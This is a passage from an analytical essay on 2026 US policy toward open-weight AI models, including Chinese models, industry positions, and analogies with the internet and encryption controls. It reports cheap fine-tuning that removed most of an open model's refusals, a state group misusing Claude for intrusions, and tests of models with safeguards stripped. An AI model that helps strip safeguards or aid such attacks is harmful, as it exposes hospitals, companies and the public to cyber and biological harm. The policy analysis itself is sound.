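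Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer. A carrier depends on its equipment supplier for spare parts and updates, but a company that runs a downloaded model on American computers needs nothing more from the developer. However, the chairs point out that models are harder to trace than equipment, because anyone can adapt one, rename it and put it into another product.

The chairs make a stronger case that companies might later have to pay for newer versions of Chinese models. Some new licences for these models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. Developers faced stricter terms in much the same way once Facebook and Google no longer needed them.

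The chairs also warn about security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, called the newest model from the Chinese laboratory Zhipu the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. An American AI developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, the developer also reported that work costing an estimated $4,400 reduced the share of harmful requests the model refused from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

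The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones, and Bot Mutiny adds the waiver:

- start an American open-weight AI initiative;
- set a standard for recording where models come from, and require an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product;
- bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
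- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

A bar on contract work could affect firms that never deal with the government, because contractors would have to ask their suppliers which models their products use. But the report targets the models' Chinese origin rather than their open weights. It says the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

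The chairs urged President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have government agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The signers of the July letter had also asked for more computing power for start-ups.

### US policy in late 2026

By 18 November the administration had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over their models. It was considering a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb said that its AI ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used Chinese ones only through approved American service providers.

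| Measure | Whom it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | Anthropic | Began on 12 June, later lifted |
| Voluntary tests before release | Developers of closed models | In place since August |
| Entity List action over distillation | Chinese laboratories | None by mid-October |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | American companies that use them | Under discussion in November |
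| Bar on federal contract work | Suppliers that use Chinese models | Recommended on 20 November |
| Support for American open models | American developers | A bill in Congress since September, and the chairs' recommendation |

The entry on distillation comes from *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), and the entry on the bill in Congress comes from *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026). The bill would also publicise the risks of Chinese models.

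Zhipu was already on the Entity List, yet customers of Vercel, an American company, used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 for expensive work in July. The list mainly controls what American firms may supply to a foreign company, and downloading that company's weights from a public site doesn't supply it with anything. Adding Moonshot to the list could make it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology, but might not stop Americans from using its Kimi models.

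Closed laboratories can also act against distillation without new laws. In October Anthropic made it harder for outsiders to extract Claude's step-by-step reasoning, after reporting further large-scale attempts to copy its models.

### Positions and commercial interests

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggested that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. The table shows both for the main companies in the dispute.

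| Company | Business | Position in 2026 | Commercial interest in open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Chip maker | Signed first, led the campaign | More models in use mean more chip sales |
| Microsoft | Cloud host and software company | Signed first | Can rent out computers for any model, but owns part of OpenAI |
| Amazon | Cloud host | Signed later | Can rent out computers for any model, but owns part of Anthropic |
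| Google | Closed laboratory and cloud host | Signed later | Open models compete with Gemini but can run on its cloud |
| OpenAI | Closed laboratory with some open models | Signed later | Cheap open models put pressure on its prices |
| Anthropic | Closed laboratory | Did not sign; opposed a ban and asked for three other measures | Cheap open models put pressure on its prices |
| Meta | Advertising | Signed first | Cheap models lower its costs and its rivals' income |
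| Andreessen Horowitz | Start-up investor | Signed first | Start-ups in its portfolio can build on open models |
| DoorDash | Business customer | Signed later | Saves money by running downloaded models |

These interests explain most of the positions, but not why OpenAI signed and Anthropic didn't, since both sell closed models and both were preparing to go public. OpenAI had released some open models, which Anthropic had not. The two companies may also have disagreed about the risks or the value of signing.

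Established companies were therefore on both sides, and the largest mostly supported open weights. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon and Google are older and bigger than Anthropic. A policy of favouring whatever incumbents opposed would have given no clear answer in July 2026. The layer explanation fits better, at least for NVIDIA, which wants open models but keeps CUDA, its software for programming its chips, proprietary.

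A company's interest in a claim makes its statements weaker evidence, but it does not make them false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that releasing very capable weights is dangerous. Suppose also that Anthropic would warn of danger 95 percent of the time if the danger is real and, because of its interest, 85 percent of the time if it is not. After hearing the warning, the official should raise the estimate only to about 53 percent. The official should discount NVIDIA's assurances in the same way. But the warning gives no reason to lower the estimate, though critics do so when they treat Anthropic's revenue as a rebuttal.

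Statements against a company's interest are usually more credible, and Amodei opposed a ban that he said would have protected his company. But much of the industry was already campaigning against a ban, so Anthropic gave up little by opposing it. On 28 July he and more than 1,300 other employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Such pacing could delay their own companies' products, though it could also hold back competitors.

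Evidence from organisations that sell neither chips nor models is more useful. NIST's assessment of Zhipu's model therefore deserves more weight than the American developer's comparison with Mythos Preview. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that is right, a government that restricts a closed model because of its hacking ability has less than a year before people can download a similar one.

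## Where open networks and open weights are alike and where they differ

In the 2026 dispute, people compared open-weight models with open broadband, free software or Huawei's radio equipment, depending on the policy they favoured. The transfer claim is about the open internet, meaning the network and its protocols, and it holds better for some features than for others.

| Feature | Open internet | Open-weight models |
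|---|---|---|
| Permission | Anyone may offer a service | Anyone may run and adapt the model, within its licence |
| Cost of entry | Free protocols and cheap servers | Free weights, but large models need expensive chips |
| Dependence on a supplier | Customers of dial-up providers could switch | Customers can change hosts or run the model themselves |
| Role of the law | Made telephone companies carry others' data | Mostly decides whether developers may publish |
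| Response to abuse | Providers can disconnect abusers, and owners can patch their machines | Nobody can recall or patch a copy that an abuser holds |
| Upkeep | Protocols last for decades | Models fall behind within months |

### What the two have in common

A founder can open a website without a network owner's approval and can build on DeepSeek's R1 model without the company's, because DeepSeek released it under a permissive licence. Some licences are more restrictive. Nobel and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate terms, and that Meta also prohibited some uses. Few start-ups need to worry about reaching 700 million users, so for newcomers open weights closely resemble open networks. But a developer can change the licence with each new model, whereas nobody can add conditions to the internet's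 basic protocols.

Most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the money to build a leading model from scratch, as an August 2026 article in Just Security observed, so they will build on open ones. Facebook's first hosting bill was $85 a month, but a large model can be expensive to run even when its weights are free. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least eleven of them. They would cost more than $310,000 at about $29,000 each, the price implied by the estimate for Meta's purchase.

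A start-up can avoid that expense by choosing a smaller model or paying a host. Cheap entry therefore depends partly on competition between hosts, as cheap dial-up access depended on competition between providers.

Open networks and open weights are most alike in reducing users' dependence on a single supplier. The June 2026 export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 required a licence for any foreign user, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. A company running a downloaded model could have kept using it.

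However, downloading the weights removes only one kind of dependence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) warns that China is repeating Huawei's strategy by giving models away and selling the products used with them. A customer who runs Qwen with Alibaba's cloud tools may become dependent on those tools. A customer who runs it on an American host can avoid that dependence, at least until the next version of the model.

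### Duties on owners and the freedom to publish

The evidence from common carriage suggests what newcomers gain when a network owner must serve them against its will. But open-weight policy mostly concerns developers who want to publish their weights, and few people want to force OpenAI to release its best model.

Free software is a closer match, but it never faced a comparable threat. Governments restricted narrow categories of code, such as strong encryption and programs that unlocked DVDs. The US Defense Department considered excluding open-source software from its systems, but a 2003 study it commissioned advised against a ban. According to Nobel and colleagues, the AI debate already includes licensing and certification schemes that would in practice forbid some open releases. Since no government banned free software in general, its history can illustrate what such a ban would put at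 risk but not what would follow.

Open networks and open weights also differ in who bears the burden. Common carriage imposed costs on AT&T, but if somebody uses a published model to attack a hospital, the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. In this respect the freedom to publish model weights resembles Section 230, which left people like Carafano without a claim against the site.

American law may already give developers of open models similar protection, though Congress never decided that it should. Nobel and colleagues explain that open licences disclaim liability, that courts seldom award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and that a developer who has given up control can argue that somebody else caused the harm. But publishing test results and safety records gives plaintiffs evidence. The law may therefore discourage developers from disclosing information that would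 help outsiders check a model, yet do little to discourage them from releasing dangerous weights.

In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025), a former Ai2 lawyer, argues that open developers should meet the same legal standards as everyone else. He proposes an exemption for scientific research by non-profits that limit access to verified researchers and forbid commercial use. This would protect some research but not the models that start-ups build on. Heavier liability could also drive out small developers who cannot afford a lawsuit, as Nobel and colleagues warn, and leave the market to companies that can.

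### Who pays for the next model

The version of the internet protocol published in 1981 still carries much of the world's traffic. An open model, by contrast, can fall behind in a few months, and catching up means paying for another round of training.

Free software also has corporate sponsors. In a 2020 survey that Nobel and colleagues cite, nearly half of the contributors said their employers paid them to work on open-source projects. But a volunteer can fix a Linux bug in an evening, and thousands of such contributions add up. Training a leading model, by contrast, requires thousands of chips working together, so someone has to commit a large sum at the start.

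Companies release models for free when this increases demand for something else they sell, such as NVIDIA's chips. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls this commoditising a complement. The article also responds to the worry that free models will remove the incentive to develop better ones. It argues that free substitutes pose little threat if customers keep paying for the best models, and that if customers switch, the best models were not worth the extra price.

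That answer leaves out timing. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on a model and expects to earn it back over twelve months. If a free model of similar quality appears after four months, the laboratory may lose money even though customers valued its work. The risk is greater if the free model is a cheap distillation of the expensive one. This is the usual argument for patents, and it supports acting against unlawful copying more than it supports limiting publication.

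The more immediate problem for supporters of open weights is that sponsors' interests change, as Meta's did. The freedom to publish weights does little good if nobody chooses to publish them. NSF's spending on the internet backbone is a better precedent than net neutrality, because NSF paid for something private companies had not yet built at that scale. Public computing power for open developers, which both the July letter and the House chairs requested, would follow that example.

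### Zittrain's argument about abuse

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, argued in 2008 that openness could undermine itself. He calls a system "generative" if anyone can write new programs for it or install programs that others have written. Outsiders improve such a system, and its success attracts more users. But anyone can also write harmful programs for it, and when these become common, people start to prefer closed systems.

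Zittrain's main early example in *Cybersecurity and the Generative Dilemma* (2008) is the Morris worm, a program that Cornell graduate student Robert Morris released on 2 November 1988. It copied itself from one computer to the next by using a flaw in an e-mail program or guessing passwords from a list of 432 common ones. Within a day it had infected an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet. Morris said he wanted to count the machines, but a bug made the program slow them down, which alerted their administrators.

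The owner of a closed network could deal with abuse more easily. In the 1970s, hackers found that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the 2,600-hertz tone that AT&T's network used to mark a line as idle. They dialled a free number, blew the whistle and made another call without paying. AT&T redesigned the signalling so that sounds on the line no longer controlled the network. Nobody could make a similar change to the internet, where people wanted to send programs as well as messages.

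The internet nevertheless grew for years without a disaster. In an essay in Boston Review, Zittrain credits three restraints: hackers disapproved of destruction, professionals ran most of the connected machines, and there was no money in harmful programs. All three later weakened. Criminals built botnets, networks of hijacked computers they controlled remotely, and one researcher estimated that these contained close to 30 million machines. Renting a botnet to attack a website reportedly cost about $50,000 a day. *How to Save the Internet*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that CERT, the emergency team created after the Morris worm, stopped counting attacks in 2004 after they quadrupled in a few years.

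Zittrain expected frightened users to move from PCs to devices like the first iPhone, which ran only Apple's programs. Steve Jobs promoted this as an advantage: "You don't want your phone to be like a PC." Zittrain accepted that the choice was reasonable for each buyer but thought everyone would lose if too many people made it. PCs gave inventors somewhere to try new programs. They also limited what makers of closed devices could impose, because people could turn to a PC instead, such as by using Skype if mobile calls were too expensive. In *The Future of the Internet* (Zittrain, 2008), he described the balance between PCs and closed devices as "slipping toward the safer appliance".

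He was partly right. Apple let outside developers in a few months later but kept its power to reject them, and Google cited malware in 2025 when it announced identity checks for Android developers. But PCs and the web survived, partly because software companies learned to install security updates automatically. Facebook and Twitter also restricted outside developers, for commercial reasons that had little to do with users' fears. Abuse can lead companies to close their systems, and it can also give them a respectable reason for restrictions they already wanted.

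The argument works differently for AI models. Someone whose PC catches a virus may buy a safer device next time, so market demand can close the system. A business that runs an open model suffers no direct harm when a stranger misuses another copy, so it has no reason to switch. The victims are mostly other people, who would turn to the government for protection. After a serious attack with an open model, voters and officials would therefore probably demand restrictions while businesses went on using open weights. Developers who want to remain free to publish have a strong interest in preventing such an attack.

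### Copies that nobody can recall

When the Morris worm spread, administrators could disconnect infected machines, remove the program and fix the flaws it had used. People running the vulnerable software wanted those fixes, but someone misusing an open-weight model has their own copy and no reason to install a safer version.

Developers can improve the next model, and companies that host open models can refuse customers who misuse them, but neither measure affects somebody who runs an old copy on their own computers. Open models differ in this way from ordinary open-source software, whose defenders rely on finding flaws in public and persuading people to update.

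An old model may become less dangerous if newer models help software companies fix the flaws it can find. But instructions for making a biological virus still work years later.

### Attackers and defenders

The July letter claimed that open weights help defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic's Amodei doubted it. In computer security, the case for open models is plausible. A bank or a hospital can run one on its own machines to search private code without sending the code to another company. Independent researchers can study an open model in ways an API does not allow.

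AI can help defenders. At a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, concluded in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The competition led to the release of free security tools, but the teams relied heavily on closed models, so the result is stronger evidence that AI and open-source software help defenders than that open weights do.

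Closed models also help attackers. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the targets. Nobody could have done this if the group had run a model on its own computers. The $4,400 modification of Zhipu's model that the House chairs described suggests that the group could also have removed an open model's safeguards cheaply.

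The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models take four to seven months to catch up with closed ones, which gives defenders a head start. Large software vendors took an average of 55 days to issue a fix in early 2007, according to Zittrain. At that speed, four months would be long enough to write fixes for newly discovered flaws, though many customers would still not have installed them. The head start helps only if defenders get the closed model promptly, which is a reason to give trusted security teams early access.

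Defenders have less time in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, whereas defending against it would take years. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. The United States authorised the first vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, so "years" overstates the development time. But vaccinating most of the world took more than a year after that, and a four-month head start would have made little difference to it.

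The evidence that models provide this kind of help is mixed. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. But answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work. That summer the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus, either with AI models or with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with nearly 7 percent of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

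That trial is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about experts or the much stronger models of late 2026. So few participants finished that it could also have missed a modest but important effect.

Developers may be able to make open models safer before release. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that they had removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data, and that the model still lacked this knowledge after they trained it on 300 million tokens of such text. However, the model was small, and it could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Anthropic has also worked with the research company AE Studio on training methods that might make open weights safer.

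On this evidence, whether openness favours attackers or defenders depends on the field. In computer security both gain, and the balance depends on how quickly people fix flaws. In biology, even a small chance of a pandemic could outweigh large commercial benefits, but that concern applies to models with dangerous biological abilities, which are a small part of what start-ups use.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

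The United States has tried before to control the spread of powerful software, including encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition. Americans could use it within the country but needed a licence to export it, and companies could usually get a licence easily only for weak versions with 40-bit keys.

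A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. A 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using idle time on his institute's computers. American companies were selling weak encryption abroad while foreign competitors could offer stronger encryption.

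Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad despite the export rules. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Supporters later exported PGP's code as a printed book, which the rules allowed, and volunteers abroad scanned it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department refused to let Bernstein publish an encryption program called Snuffle or the academic paper describing it. Bernstein argued that this violated his First Amendment right to free speech. A trial court agreed in 1996, and in 1999 an appeals court held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.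 The appeals court's ruling covered only source code, the version of a program that people write and read.

The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. According to Rozenshtein, the government settled before those judges ruled and let Bernstein post the work. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have cited it. The government may still be able to restrict code that counts as speech. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

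In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed the encryption export controls it had taken over. Companies could export strong encryption to most customers after a one-time review, and anyone could post publicly available source code online after telling the government where to find it. Some limits remained, including those on sanctioned countries. Pressure for the change came from the Bernstein case, software companies losing foreign sales, and the growing need for secure online shopping.

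The comparison is a reason to be cautious about trying to stop people from copying published files. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open-source AI would be easy to get around and could disrupt American innovation. American limits on open models would probably also lead more people to use Chinese ones, just as limits on encryption encouraged people to use foreign products. The encryption limits also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed to meet the export rules, which attackers could exploit.

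But open weights differ from encryption in how they can be misused and in what it takes to make them. Encryption mainly protects its user, though it can also hide a crime from the police, whereas an AI model can help carry out an attack. A graduate student could write a strong encryption program, but developers of leading models need thousands of advanced chips. A government can restrict access to those chips before training begins, which it could not do with Snuffle.

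The legal analogy is uncertain too. Rozenshtein thinks model weights are mainly instructions to a machine, because even a skilled engineer cannot understand billions of numbers by reading them. Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a "clear claim" to protection as speech because of what they contain and how developers make them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system. These could include firm deadlines and access to a judge, which the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion criticised the encryption rules for lacking.

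### Policies that the precedents support

**Access to APIs and computing power.** Common carriage is the best precedent for making the owners of a bottleneck serve competitors on equal terms. In AI, those owners might be companies that control chips, cloud computing or the closed models on which other firms build. Nobel and colleagues say that opening weights achieves little if a handful of firms control the computing power. The study of Bell's patents supports this view, since free patents had no measurable effect in the market where newcomers still had to go through the monopolist.

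Equal-access rules need close monitoring, as AT&T's long resistance to the FCC showed. They are also harder to justify where customers have a real choice. In late 2026, customers could choose among several leading laboratories and many hosts, so the case for these rules was weaker for APIs than for the chip software that ties developers to NVIDIA.

A laboratory must also be able to refuse dangerous customers. But like Facebook's 2013 rule, OpenAI's ban on using its models' answers to develop competing models restricts competitors, so OpenAI would have to defend it on commercial grounds.

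**Freedom to release below a tested risk level.** The free release of the web's code is a reason to leave developers alone when publication does little harm, but not to exempt every model from safety rules. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but also rejects exempting them from duties to reduce risk.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what someone could do with the model after removing its safeguards. It trained the model to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber attacks, and found that it still performed worse than o3, an earlier closed model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk threshold. An outside evaluator should repeat such tests, since the developer has an interest in passing them.

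Choosing the threshold is difficult. Faster computers made the 40-bit limit obsolete, and a fixed limit for AI could go out of date in months. A government could instead ask how much danger a new model adds to what people can already download. But if it looked only at the increase, a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model even though each step passed the test. The government would therefore also need a limit on absolute risk, at least for biological weapons.

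**Limits on government purchasing.** A government may set conditions for systems it pays for, as NSF did with its backbone. If suppliers cannot tell which products contain Chinese models, a ban on those models in federal contracts could deter businesses, as NSF's unclear rules did. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) instead proposes requiring safety tests for Chinese models, as for any others. Tests are better than a ban at finding dangerous abilities, though a government may still have reasons to avoid depending on a foreign supplier for sensitive work.

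The export controls on encryption are a poor precedent for restricting weights that people have already published. In January 2025, the Biden administration avoided this problem with a rule that covered advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models but excluded published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an online essay, examines this exclusion. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

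Khawam argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, because a factory has to make each chip and nobody can download a copy. But Nobel and colleagues expect chip controls to push developers towards closed products. Access to closed models is another chokepoint. The June order showed that the government could use it quickly, but the order also cut off American customers.
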